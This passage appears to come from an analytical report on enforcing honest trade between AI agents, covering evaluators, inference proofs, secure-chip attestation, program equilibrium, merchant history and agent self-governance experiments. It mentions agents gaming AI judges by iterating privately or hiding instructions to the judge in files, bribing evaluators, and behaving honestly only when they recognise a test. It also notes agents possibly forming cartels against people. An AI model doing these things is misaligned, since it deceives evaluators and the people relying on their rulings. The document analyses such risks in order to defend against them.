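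Liability therefore looks like a safer basis than reputation for markets of agents like these. GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, and a newer one might be shrewder at both buying and cheating.

### Who decides whether the work was good

Judges in a real market will make mistakes, and some will take bribes, but neither simulation modeled this. TruthMarketTwin's software checked each challenge against the product's true quality, so a challenge succeeded only if the claim was false. Under Erlei and Meub's liability rule, sellers could not choose a treatment that would fail.

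A judge's mistakes weaken warrants in two ways. Suppose liars lose their $8 stake with probability *p* and honest sellers lose theirs with probability *q*. Lying earns 6 − 8*p* and honesty earns 4 − 8*q*, so honesty pays better only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one quarter. Mistakes also attract false complaints. A challenge costs $1 and can win $8, so a buyer gains by challenging good work whenever the chance of a wrong ruling is above one in eight. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time in both directions, buyers gain by challenging everything. Lying still doesn't pay, since it loses an average of 40 cents, but honest sellers' average profit falls by 40%, from $4 to $2.40.

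Bribery is harder to fix by raising the stake. If the coding agent has submitted junk for $100 and deposited another $100, acceptance is worth $200 more to it than rejection, so it would pay the evaluator almost that much to accept the work. A bigger stake makes cheating more expensive but also increases the bribe the agent would be willing to pay.

Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can accept or reject work arbitrarily, and their design provides no way to appeal. For valuable jobs they suggest relying on the evaluator's reputation or requiring it to put up a stake, but then somebody has to judge the evaluator. Their sample program also pays the evaluator's fee only if the evaluator accepts the work, which gives even an honest evaluator a reason to be lenient. World Chain, a blockchain that verifies that its users are human, has adopted the standard, and EtherWorld's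 *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that jobs there can require a verified human as evaluator. This makes it harder for a seller to approve its own work through a second account, but a verified human can still take a bribe, and hiring one costs too much for a ten-cent job.

Juries spread the decision among several people. Kleros, a dispute service on Ethereum, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its token, and a larger deposit raises the chance of being drawn. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and the others lose part of their deposit. These incentives are meant to make jurors vote for the truth because they expect the others to do the same. A party holding a quarter of the deposited tokens has about a 16% chance of controlling a jury of three, which falls to about 7% if the loser appeals to a jury of seven.

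Rewarding jurors for agreeing with the majority can let someone bribe them without paying anything, as Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described in 2015. Suppose jurors gain $5 for voting with the majority and lose $5 otherwise. The owner of a broken program promises $11 to any juror who votes that it works but is outvoted. That juror would lose $5 and collect $11, ending up with $6 instead of the $5 earned by voting honestly with the majority. A juror who expects most others to approve the program should also approve it, to gain $5 rather than lose $5. If every juror reasons this way, they all approve the program, and the owner pays nothing because no one who approved it was outvoted.

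Token holders have made at least one widely criticised ruling. In March 2025 the betting site Polymarket ran a market, with about $7 million in trades, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States that month. No agreement had been reached, but holders of the UMA token, who settle Polymarket's disputes, ruled that one had. Press reports traced about a quarter of the votes to a single holder. Polymarket gave no refunds. One bad ruling does not show how often such votes go wrong, but this question was much easier to settle than whether an invoice program is good enough, because anyone could look up the answer.

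AI judges are cheap enough for small jobs and can read a whole program in seconds. But the coding agent can run the same model privately and revise its work until the model approves, whether or not the program has improved. It can also hide instructions to the judge in the file. If both agents use the same model, the judge may overlook foreign currencies for the same reason the coding agent did. A panel of models from different companies would reduce the risk of such shared errors but cost more.

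The firm and the coding agent can leave less to any evaluator's judgment by agreeing on a test before any money changes hands. They might require the program to convert 200 sample invoices, 20 of them in foreign currencies, without an error. The evaluator then only has to run the test, and either side can repeat it to check the ruling.

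## Checking an agent's work and binding its future actions

A test on sample invoices works because anyone can run the finished program. Other products are harder to test. A buyer of legal advice sees only the text, and can't easily tell whether the expensive model it paid for wrote it or a cheap one did. Verification lets the buyer check how the seller produced an answer. Commitment also reduces the need for trust, by having an agent give up the ability to cheat, or make cheating unprofitable, before the deal begins.

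### Running the model again

A checker can repeat the seller's computation and compare the results. It needs the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves), the whole prompt, and the random seed the seller used to choose between likely words. If the results match, the buyer knows this model gave this answer.

However, an honest seller can fail the comparison. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that the numbers inside a model vary slightly with the software and with how the computer groups its requests. These variations can change a word, which then alters every word after it. Checkers can allow for small differences, or the seller can use a version of the model that computes in whole numbers and always gives the same result.

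Repeating everything roughly doubles the cost, so some schemes repeat only a random part. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the seller records a fingerprint of the model's intermediate results before it learns which of them a random draw will select. Any checker can then recompute the selected ones and challenge a mismatch. If a share *s* of the work is wrong, *k* random checks find at least one error with probability

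1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

If 10% of the work is wrong, 20 random checks will find an error 88% of the time, and 44 will find one 99% of the time. Random checks will usually miss a single wrong step in a long computation, but they don't have to catch everything if the seller has a stake to lose. Gatta and colleagues note that validation complements reputation by reducing what an agent can expect to gain from misconduct. If a cheaper model would save the coding agent $20 and getting caught would cost it a $100 stake, switching models loses money on average once checkers catch more than one in five switches.

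Somebody also has to settle disputes between the seller and the checker. A developer on Ethereum's forum described a system in which any observer can dispute a result during a set period after the seller delivers it. The two sides repeatedly divide the disputed computation into eight parts and keep the part where their results first differ. Eleven rounds are enough to narrow 4 billion steps to one, which takes little computation to check. The loser forfeits a deposit to the winner.

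These checks are of little use if the seller keeps its model secret. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed models never have the weights, the full prompt or the seed. Even with an open model, the checker has to see the buyer's data, and an accounting firm may not want to send its clients' invoices to strangers.

### Attestation by a secure chip

Many processors and some AI chips can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, which is meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research group FAR.AI, describes the result as proof that nobody has tampered with the code on the chip. The buyer compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expected, such as one that loads a particular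 model with particular instructions.

This is fast, because nobody has to repeat the work, and the weights and the buyer's data can stay private. But the buyer has to trust the chip's maker, and Song adds that the method also depends on the chip's built-in software and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use. Physical attacks are a particular problem when the seller owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated a physical attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server chips, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. A seller with such a key could sign a false statement about what it was running. The buyer could insist that the seller rent its machine from a large cloud company, but the buyer would then be relying on that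 company.

### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the buyer doesn't have to trust the chip. The seller publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. With each answer, the seller then includes a proof that the committed model produces exactly this output from the given prompt and seed. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

Checking can take far less work than running the model because most of a model's work is long sums, and a method called sumcheck can verify a sum without adding it up. For example, the seller might claim that the values of *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 3*x* + 2*xy* add up to 12 across the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

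1. The seller adds up the two cases for *y* and sends the result as a formula in *x*, which is 2 + 8*x*. The buyer checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12.
2. The buyer picks a random *x*, say 5, which turns the formula into 42. The seller now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 42, and sends 16 + 10*y*. The buyer checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 42.
3. The buyer picks a random *y*, say 7, which gives 86, and checks that *g*(5, 7) is also 86.

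A seller who had claimed 13 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a random *x* would almost certainly leave the seller with another false number to justify in each round, until the last step exposed the false claim. Each round halves the number of terms, so 30 rounds can check a sum of a billion terms. Real systems draw the random numbers from an enormous range and check the last value against the commitment.

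Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the available systems, and Solberg describes two more: Sable, which Solberg built, and Anthropic's FlashProve. The table shows how many tokens (words or parts of words) each system can process per second on one graphics processor.

| System | Model size, in parameters | Tokens per second | Proof size |
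|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | 5–8 MB |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | 111 | 19 MB |

The comparison is rough because the systems use different processors and prove somewhat different things. FlashProve, for example, checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage by default. Attestable reported its own figure and, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, calls its benchmarks alpha results.

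Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If the coding agent used a million tokens on the invoice job, proving them at that rate would cost about $16, most of its $20 profit. Even one short proof would be hard to justify for a ten-cent purchase of exchange rates.

Checking a random sample of a model's computation is much faster than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the seller commits to all of the model's intermediate results and reveals only a few randomly chosen paths through them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. The method may miss a small deviation in any one answer, so it suits sellers that answer many requests and face a penalty if caught.

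Full proofs also require a model that works in whole numbers, which may answer differently from the original. In one test, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The difference probably matters less than that figure suggests, since whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Song's design lets the seller keep its normal software and checks random pieces of the work, allowing for rounding. But with the default settings, a seller could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

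Another drawback of Sable for owners of secret models is that its proofs reveal a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to recover them. FlashProve, by contrast, hides the weights.

### A correct computation can give bad advice

A valid proof shows that a particular model wrote the invoice program, but the program may still mishandle foreign currencies. Song lists the truth of information from outside tools among the things a proof does not cover. If the coding agent looks up exchange rates on a fake website, the proof will be valid even though the rates are wrong. The owner may also have told the model to favour the owner's products. A proof can show that these instructions have not changed since the owner committed to them, but that doesn't help a buyer who cannot read them.

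With proofs, an owner can't quietly replace an expensive model with a cheap one, so old ratings are more informative. Proofs may be even more useful for checking an evaluator. The firm and the coding agent could agree that a particular model with particular instructions will decide whether the work is acceptable. The evaluator would then have to prove that its ruling came from that model, so bribing it to lie about the ruling would achieve nothing. The coding agent could still try to fool the model.

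ERC-8004's Validation Registry was meant to record such checks, but it was not running on the main networks that Xiong and colleagues studied up to May 2026. Later evidence suggests that it still isn't running. 0G Labs (2026) reports that the official deployment on its blockchain, which the standard's developers accepted on 11 June, consists of the identity and reputation registries. *ERC-8004 contracts* describes the validation part as still under discussion with secure-chip developers, which fits Singh's account of its withdrawal.

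### Programs that read each other

Verification looks at work that an agent has already done. The prisoner's dilemma arises earlier, when each agent decides whether to be honest without being able to rely on the other. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a solution called program equilibrium. Each side hands in a program that will make its decision, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both hand in this one:

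> If the other program's text is identical to mine, be honest. Otherwise, cheat.

Both programs are honest, and each side scores 2. If either side submits a different program, the other side's program cheats, and the side that switched scores at most 1. Neither side gains by switching, so honesty is stable even if the agents meet only once.

The arrangement is fragile because it depends on the two programs having identical text. An extra space in one program makes both of them cheat. Equally honest programs written in different programming languages would also cheat each other. Mutual cheating is also a stable outcome, because if one side's program always cheats, the other can do no better than cheat.

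Later researchers designed programs that respond to what the other program does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes one called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will be honest with it. It is honest if it finds one and cheats otherwise. When two FairBots meet, this seems circular, because each one's honesty depends on proving the other's. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the problem. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The FairBots' code guarantees that if there is a proof that both will be honest, both will be honest. Such a proof therefore exists, and a long enough search will find it even if the two programs' texts differ.

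Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a program that simulates the other one. With a small probability, say 5%, it is honest without running the simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would treat it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain is honest, so all the others are too. A program that always cheats scores 1 against it 95% of the time and 3 otherwise, an average of 1.1, compared with 2 for an honest one.

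None of this guarantees a fair deal. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* notes that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each side gets at least what it could secure alone. For example, the coding agent could use a program that cheats 40% of the time if the purchasing agent accepts those terms and always cheats if it objects. The purchasing agent would average 1.2 by accepting and 1 by objecting, so it has reason to accept.

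### Mediators and side payments

Tennenholtz and Dov Monderer also studied mediators, which make decisions for any player that asks them to. These mediators can't force anyone to use them and don't impose fines. Suppose a mediator announces that it will act honestly for both agents if both use it, but will cheat on behalf of an agent that uses it alone. If both use it, each scores 2. If one leaves and cheats, that agent scores 1, because the mediator then cheats on behalf of the other. Using the mediator is at least as good as acting alone whatever the other agent does, so an agent doesn't have to guess whether the other will join.

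Agents can also agree to a contract with side payments, in which each promises to compensate the other if it cheats. Suppose the compensation is worth 1.5. An agent that cheats an honest partner now scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 from an honest deal. An honest agent with a cheating partner scores 1.5, more than the 1 it would get by cheating too, since the two payments would then cancel out. Honesty is therefore better whatever the partner does, provided the payments are certain. Each arrangement depends on a different kind of enforcement.

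| Arrangement | What makes it binding | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that read each other | The program an agent shows is the one that decides | The other program's text or behaviour |
| Mediator | Agents cannot take back control, and the mediator follows its announced rule | Which agents are using it |
| Side payments | Someone can collect the money from a cheat | Who cheated |

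Andreas Haupt and colleagues proved in 2024 that contracts with side payments lead self-interested agents to the best joint outcome in a broad class of games, if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and everyone can observe everything that matters. The invoice job doesn't meet the second condition, because the firm may not discover the fault for a month. A mediator also has trouble with this job because it can send the firm's $100 but can't write a good program for the coding agent, so somebody has to judge the work, as with escrow.

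### What AI agents can use

AI agents are poor candidates for program equilibrium in its original form. An agent's behaviour depends on billions of weights. Its owner usually keeps these secret, and nobody can read them and reliably predict what the agent will do. The agent may also answer the same prompt differently each time.

An agent can write a short program for a single deal and let the program make its decisions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games this way in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, and both cooperative and deceptive programs emerged. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* has language models interpret each other's code approximately, which requires no exact match or formal proof, but the models can misread the code. The other side also has to know that the program it was shown is the one making the decisions. A smart contract can guarantee this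 for money it already holds, and a secure chip could attest to it for other decisions.

A buyer can also test an agent in simulated trials without seeing its code, but an agent that recognises a trial can be honest during it and cheat afterwards. Copies of the same model might also cooperate because each expects the other to think as it does, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. But an owner can fake such a signal, and copies with different instructions may behave very differently, as Erlei and Meub's dishonest and fair-minded sellers did.

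Contracts look more practical, because an agent can sign one without revealing how it thinks. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), AI agents wrote their own contracts, in forms ranging from ordinary language to code. Code leaves less room for argument about what the agents agreed to, but some terms, such as "the program should suit an accountant", are hard to write as code.

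### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is putting nearly £50 million into work on these problems. In the programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco argue that agents need a way to make contracts "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries". They think researchers can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents, because good security should limit what an untrustworthy agent can do.

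Obadia and Greco expect cheaper contracts to make new kinds of deals possible. A delivery van's agent might pay residents' agents a few pence for the pollution on their street. A lender might prove that it had deleted an applicant's financial records after making its decision. They suggest enforcing low-stakes agreements with secure chips now, and using cryptography where the stakes justify the cost or the calculation is small. They acknowledge that agents might also use these tools to form cartels against people.

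One of ARIA's early projects looked at whether agents can write and enforce their own contracts. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes work with Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa in which two agents that did not trust each other negotiated an agreement and turned it into a smart contract. Marro thinks such agents could make deals that are now too small to be worth negotiating, and he wants to extend the method to groups of up to 1,000 agents.

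Marro says that these contracts create enforcement systems "that cannot be undermined". That may be true of money locked in a contract if the code has no mistakes and no administrator can change it. But agents can make mistakes when they draft a contract in seconds, and even a perfect contract needs reliable information about whether the invoice program works.

ARIA plans to test such tools in an Arena, a physical site in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. The thesis proposes scoring agents on whether they complete their tasks and follow their security rules, such as not leaking data, so an agent could not win by refusing to deal with anyone.

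ARIA now expects to launch the Arena in early 2027, instead of the third quarter of 2026 as it had planned. It is building the site with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and has set aside a prize pool of several million pounds, according to its *Scaling Trust* page. The Arena should provide better evidence than a simulation with scripted cheating, because attackers will have a reason to invent new ways to cheat. But its organisers will set the rules and score the agents, so it will have a central operator, which an agent-centric market lacks.

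## Traders' own rules, courts and liability

Merchants traded with strangers long before online platforms existed, often where no court could help them. A merchant who cheated one trader could lose the business of many others, and some groups of traders wrote their own rules and appointed their own judges. AI agents could do the same. Public law can also enforce deals without a platform, but it binds people and companies, so a cheated buyer first has to find the principal behind the agent.

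### When strangers punish a cheat

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied traders who keep changing partners. A trader who cheats may never meet the victim again, but later partners can punish the cheat on the victim's behalf, which is called community enforcement.

Traders can deter cheating even if each knows only its own experience. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a method called contagion, in which every trader is honest until somebody cheats it, then cheats everyone it meets. Its victims do the same, so the number of cheats roughly doubles each round until the original cheat has nobody left to exploit. If traders are paired at random, cheating reaches half of them in about 10 rounds in a market of 1,000, and in about 20 rounds in a market of a million. An agent that trades many times a day would therefore soon be worse off for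 having cheated, even in a very large market.

The threat works only if hardly anyone cheats for other reasons. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky assumed that each trader has a small chance of being one that always cheats, perhaps because of a fault. A large market will contain some of these traders, and they will set off the collapse whatever the others do. An ordinary trader's honesty then makes almost no difference to how others treat it, so it may as well cheat too. In a large enough market, the average score falls close to that of mutual cheating, however patient the traders are.

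Recognising partners doesn't help much if each pair rarely meets, because a trader learns about only one other trader per round. If partners also gossip before each deal, telling each other what they think of everybody else, news spreads fast enough for traders to punish individual cheats. AI agents could exchange a million such opinions in seconds, but the opinions have to be honest, and false ones are just as easy to send.

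Kandori also showed that cooperation is much easier to sustain if each trader carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes according to known rules. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, give a simple version, much like Friedman and Resnick's rule for traders with lasting names. An offender earns back a good label by staying honest while the next partner cheats it. With the scores from the invoice job, traders stay honest if a point in the next round is worth at least half a point today, the same threshold as for two agents that keep meeting, even though no pair here has to meet twice.

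### A judge who cannot seize anything

Somebody has to keep the labels up to date. Milgrom and colleagues had in mind the Champagne fairs, which were the centre of European trade in the late 12th and early 13th centuries. A merchant could sell bad cloth there and be home in another country before the buyer noticed. In their model, no two traders ever meet twice and nobody sees other people's deals. A judge, whom they call the law merchant, keeps records but cannot seize goods or jail anyone. Each deal has six steps:

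1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two traders deal honestly or cheat.
3. The victim of a cheat can pay to complain, but only after having made the check in step 1.
4. The judge investigates and, if the complaint is valid, orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge puts any refusal on the permanent record.

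Traders deal honestly if both have made the check and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade.

Suppose the accounting firm pays the coding agent $100 in advance. As before, the agent earns $20 from good work and $80 from junk. A check costs each side $1 and a complaint costs $10. The judge has to award at least $60 in damages, or the agent would still gain by sending junk and paying up. Damages also have to exceed the $10 cost of complaining, or the firm would not bother, and $60 is enough for that. But if the damages are more than the agent's future trade is worth, the agent will refuse to pay and the firm will get nothing. Each later job is worth $19 to the agent after the check, so it will pay $60 only if it expects a little more than three further jobs, and refund the full $100 only if it expects more than five.

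The restriction in step 3 solves a problem that the ratings on ERC-8004 also have. Checking a partner's record mainly protects other traders, because these checks make cheating unprofitable, so each trader would rather leave them to everybody else. The judge accepts complaints only from traders who made the check, which gives each trader a selfish reason to do it. If the system works, nobody cheats or complains, and the only cost is $1 per trader per job.

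The arrangement can work even under bad conditions. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating brings seven times the profit of honest trade, a check costs a third of the honest profit, and half the value of any payment is lost on the way. Traders still stay honest if they value the next round's income at 90% of today's.

But judges can be corrupt. In an extension of the model, the judge threatens to report a false unpaid judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. Traders can resist this if they expect that paying once will lead to more demands. They refuse and miss one deal, and the judge loses the fee for the check. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop a trader with a real unpaid judgment from paying the judge to hide it. In the example, a clean record would let the coding agent make $79 by cheating its next customer, and it could share that money with the judge.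 A public blockchain would help by preventing the judge from showing different records to different people, but the judge could still sell the ruling itself.

For AI agents, the bigger problem is that the model assumes traders keep the same names. If the coding agent could take a new name for $5 and win back its customers at once, it would refuse to pay damages above $5.

### What the history supports

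Historians dispute that the fairs worked this way. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) argues that the fairs had no private judges and that a public court sat throughout each one. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the story of a separate merchants' law a myth and finds that merchants had little need for such a law. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) survey many such cases and reject the view that private institutions successfully replaced public ones.

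This makes the fairs weak evidence that traders can manage without a public authority, but it does not refute the model. In the model, the judge can be a local official, as long as the official has no power over traders who have gone home. Milgrom and colleagues also acknowledge that the fairs controlled entry and jailed cheats they caught.

A similar dispute concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the 11th century. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could easily have kept the money. Avner Greif argued that the traders relied on a coalition in which, if an agent cheated one member, the others heard about it by letter and stopped hiring that agent. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reply that the traders used the courts, and that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that such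 a coalition existed.

In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif says that the critics changed their position. In 2008 they called the legal system the main means of enforcement, but by 2012 they thought the evidence too thin to say how much courts mattered compared with reputation. Greif accepts that both generally matter, but maintains that the Maghribi traders relied on their coalition much more than Genoese merchants did. The two sides are closer than their language suggests, and neither offers a clear case of reputation working without courts.

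The diamond trade is a better-documented example. *Two-Tier Market Institutions* (Dixit, 2004) draws on research by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein. At the time, the trade had 20 exchanges, called bourses, and the one in New York had about 2,000 members. Each bourse settled its members' disputes by arbitration. If a dealer refused to pay an award, every bourse in the world displayed the dealer's name and photograph in its clubroom. This closely resembles the law merchant's list of unpaid judgments, except that the photograph makes it hard for a dealer to return under another name. Dealers don't rely on this publicity alone, because New York courts can enforce arbitration awards.

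Masten and Prufer (2014) argue that a trading community's own sanctions can supplement courts, but that courts weaken those sanctions. One likely reason is that a dealer loses less by being shunned by the community if outsiders will still sign contracts that a court would enforce.

Elinor Ostrom studied a different problem, how people manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the arrangements that lasted tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource and rules that users could change. They also tended to have monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small and rose for repeat offenders, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Laboratory experiments suggest the same. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reports that Ostrom's groups achieved 37% of the best possible result when they could not communicate,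 and 97–100% when they could talk repeatedly and penalise one another. People also obeyed rules they had made themselves more than identical rules imposed from outside.

In an open market, buyers' willingness to trust sellers they don't know is also a shared resource. A seller who cheats uses up some of that trust, as Nosko and Tadelis saw on eBay. But Ostrom's users could see who was fishing and could not leave the lake and return under a new identity.

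### Why growth weakens these systems

*Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit, 2003) models traders who meet and hear about their neighbours more often than distant strangers. Distant partners offer larger gains, but traders stay honest without outside enforcement only with fairly close neighbours. Everyone is honest only if the market is small enough. If it grows beyond that size, the distance over which traders are honest is likely to shrink.

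The cost of monitoring each deal also rises as the market grows. In Dixit's 2004 model, traders are spread evenly around a circle, on which distance can stand for geography, culture or type of business. One organisation monitors every deal, at a cost proportional to its distance from the trader. If the circle is 100 miles around, the average distance is 25 miles. Doubling the circle doubles that distance, so each deal costs twice as much to monitor. Ten local organisations could reduce the average on the original circle to 2.5 miles, but they would have to keep one another informed about cheats, as the diamond bourses do through a world federation.

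The Maghribi had no such second level. According to Dixit, they rarely hired Muslims or even other Jews as agents, although doing so would have been very profitable if those agents could have been trusted, and this limited their expansion into new regions. eBay had similar trouble as it grew. Its chief executive, Meg Whitman, said that staff had expected to face fraud once its users were more like the population of New York City than that of Los Gatos, a small Californian town.

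Some of the conditions that hold for diamond dealers also hold for AI agents:

| Condition | Diamond dealers | AI agents on an open network |
|---|---|---|
| Names last | Yes, because other dealers know their faces | No, unless someone ties the name to a principal |
| News travels cheaply | Yes, through the bourses | Yes, almost free and instant |
| News is accurate | Mostly, because arbitrators hear both sides | Doubtful, because false reports are cheap |
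| Others punish cheats | Yes, by custom | Possible, but owners may prefer a cheap offer from a known cheat |
| Future trade is valuable | Yes, often for a whole career | Varies, since a model may be obsolete in months |

Agents therefore most easily meet the condition that limited the Maghribi traders, but have the most trouble with one that small communities could take for granted. Dixit made a related point about the internet in 2004, writing that technology had largely removed the obstacles to communicating with large numbers of people, but that doing so accurately was still difficult.

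Peter Leeson is more optimistic about large, diverse groups. *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* argues that strangers can show they are trustworthy before they trade by taking costly steps to become more like their partners, as traders did in precolonial Africa. This works if the steps cost a cheat more than they could steal. An AI agent can copy another group's customs and way of speaking for free, so its signals would have to require money or effort that it cannot fake.

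### Rules that agents cannot break

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, have built rules into the software. In the 1990s and 2000s, a group of mainly Spanish researchers developed electronic institutions, partly by modelling a fish auction. Each agent has a role, such as buyer or seller, that determines which messages it can send at each stage of a deal. Agents can communicate only through a program called a governor, which blocks any message that the rules do not permit at that stage. For example, a buyer might be unable to leave the auction before paying for its fish.

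This removes the need to detect and punish some kinds of cheating. Smart contracts similarly block the release of money before a deadline. But a governor can check only whether a move is allowed, so an electronic institution still needs an evaluator to judge the invoice program. Someone also has to write the rules and run the governors.

AgentCity, which Ruan and Zhang designed for agents with different owners, lets the agents write many of the rules. It divides power three ways. Agents propose and vote on rules in the form of smart contracts, ordinary software carries out the work under those contracts, and humans judge what went wrong. Every agent is linked to a human principal, who receives its rewards and penalties. The idea is that anyone can read the contracts the agents have agreed to, even though nobody can follow the reasoning of a thousand agents.

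Agents set budgets, deadlines and quality standards for particular tasks, while humans control the basic rules, including minimum stakes and how quickly reputations change. Four kinds of official agents register members, run debates, inspect the work, and turn decisions into code. These officials cannot vote or hold stakes.

Ruan and Zhang expect agents to behave well collectively if most owners are reasonable and each keeps their own agent in line. That is plausible when the harm an agent does also hurts its owner, but many owners would be happy with an agent that profits at other people's expense. Their design, AgentCity, also depends on a registrar that correctly identifies every principal, and on officials that the system itself supplies. Ruan and Zhang leave the election of those officials to future work. They planned an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents, but Gregory Rehm, a researcher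 at Meta, writes in a later paper that AgentCity reports no completed evaluation.

### Agents that rewrite their own rules

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested agents that make their own laws. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. The fish they leave in the lake double in number before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. After each catch, the agents discuss what to do and can propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tests each law and shows voters a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority applies in every later round and can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member.

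Rehm ran the game with eight AI models from four companies. The table shows in how many of 40 runs per case a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Expelled members do not count as starved. Five agents need 35 fish a round.

| Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 by the end | 5.0% | 5.0% |
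| Falls to 56 | 28 by the end | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there were enough fish for everyone, though the improvement could be due to chance after correction for the number of comparisons Rehm made. Laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

In the poorest lake, 28 fish are exactly enough for four agents, so expelling one of the five members early enough could save the other four. The agents understood this and often proposed it, but then voted it down. Across all three lakes, they passed 35.4% of proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of proposals whose preview named a member to expel. Giving the group a reserve of 100 fish raised its success rate in the poorest lake to 27.5%, nearly always with all five members still there. Letting the models reason for longer raised the rate to the same level, but every successful group had expelled a member. Letting a single agent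 pass laws without a vote raised the rate to 15%, though that increase may be due to chance.

The way a law was presented had a large effect on votes. Rehm took one real proposal and changed only when the expulsion would happen. Votes in favour were 8% when it was immediate, so that the preview named the victim, and 55% when it would happen in a later round. Showing voters the full code did not close the gap. Adding one sentence could also raise agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

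Agents in a market would probably be more willing to expel a cheat than these agents were to expel a blameless neighbour. The effect of presentation is more worrying. A seller's agent could propose a rule that will exclude a competitor next month, and voters might pass it because the preview shows no one being excluded today. The models Rehm tested include small ones such as GPT-5.4 Nano, and the best models of late 2026 may read such proposals more carefully.

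### Who is bound by an agent's contract

If the coding agent promises that its program can handle foreign currencies and the program cannot, the accounting firm cannot sue the agent, because the agent has no legal existence of its own. Xu notes that an agent needs a legal entity to sponsor it before it can make a binding agreement.

If there is such an entity, US law already recognises deals that software makes. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. Under the federal E-Sign Act, likewise, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, provided the law can attribute the agent's action to the person it would bind.

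The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. If a human employee does so, the employer is usually bound only if the employee had authority or the employer made it look that way. But according to a leading summary of US agency law, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, so a court might treat the program as a tool and its offer as the owner's own. Suppose the firm tells the purchasing agent to spend no more than $100, but it agrees to pay $1,000. If the seller had seen a signed mandate with that limit, the firm would have a strong case for refusing to pay. Without such a mandate, the firm might well have to pay.

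The European Union requires its members to allow electronic contracts, but mostly leaves national law to decide when an agent's unexpected promise binds its owner. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, point out that the EU's common rules on signatures have three levels, from a typed name to a certified signature with the force of a handwritten one. They suggest matching identity checks to the stakes in the same way, so that a two-dollar purchase of data needs less proof of identity than a five-million-euro contract.

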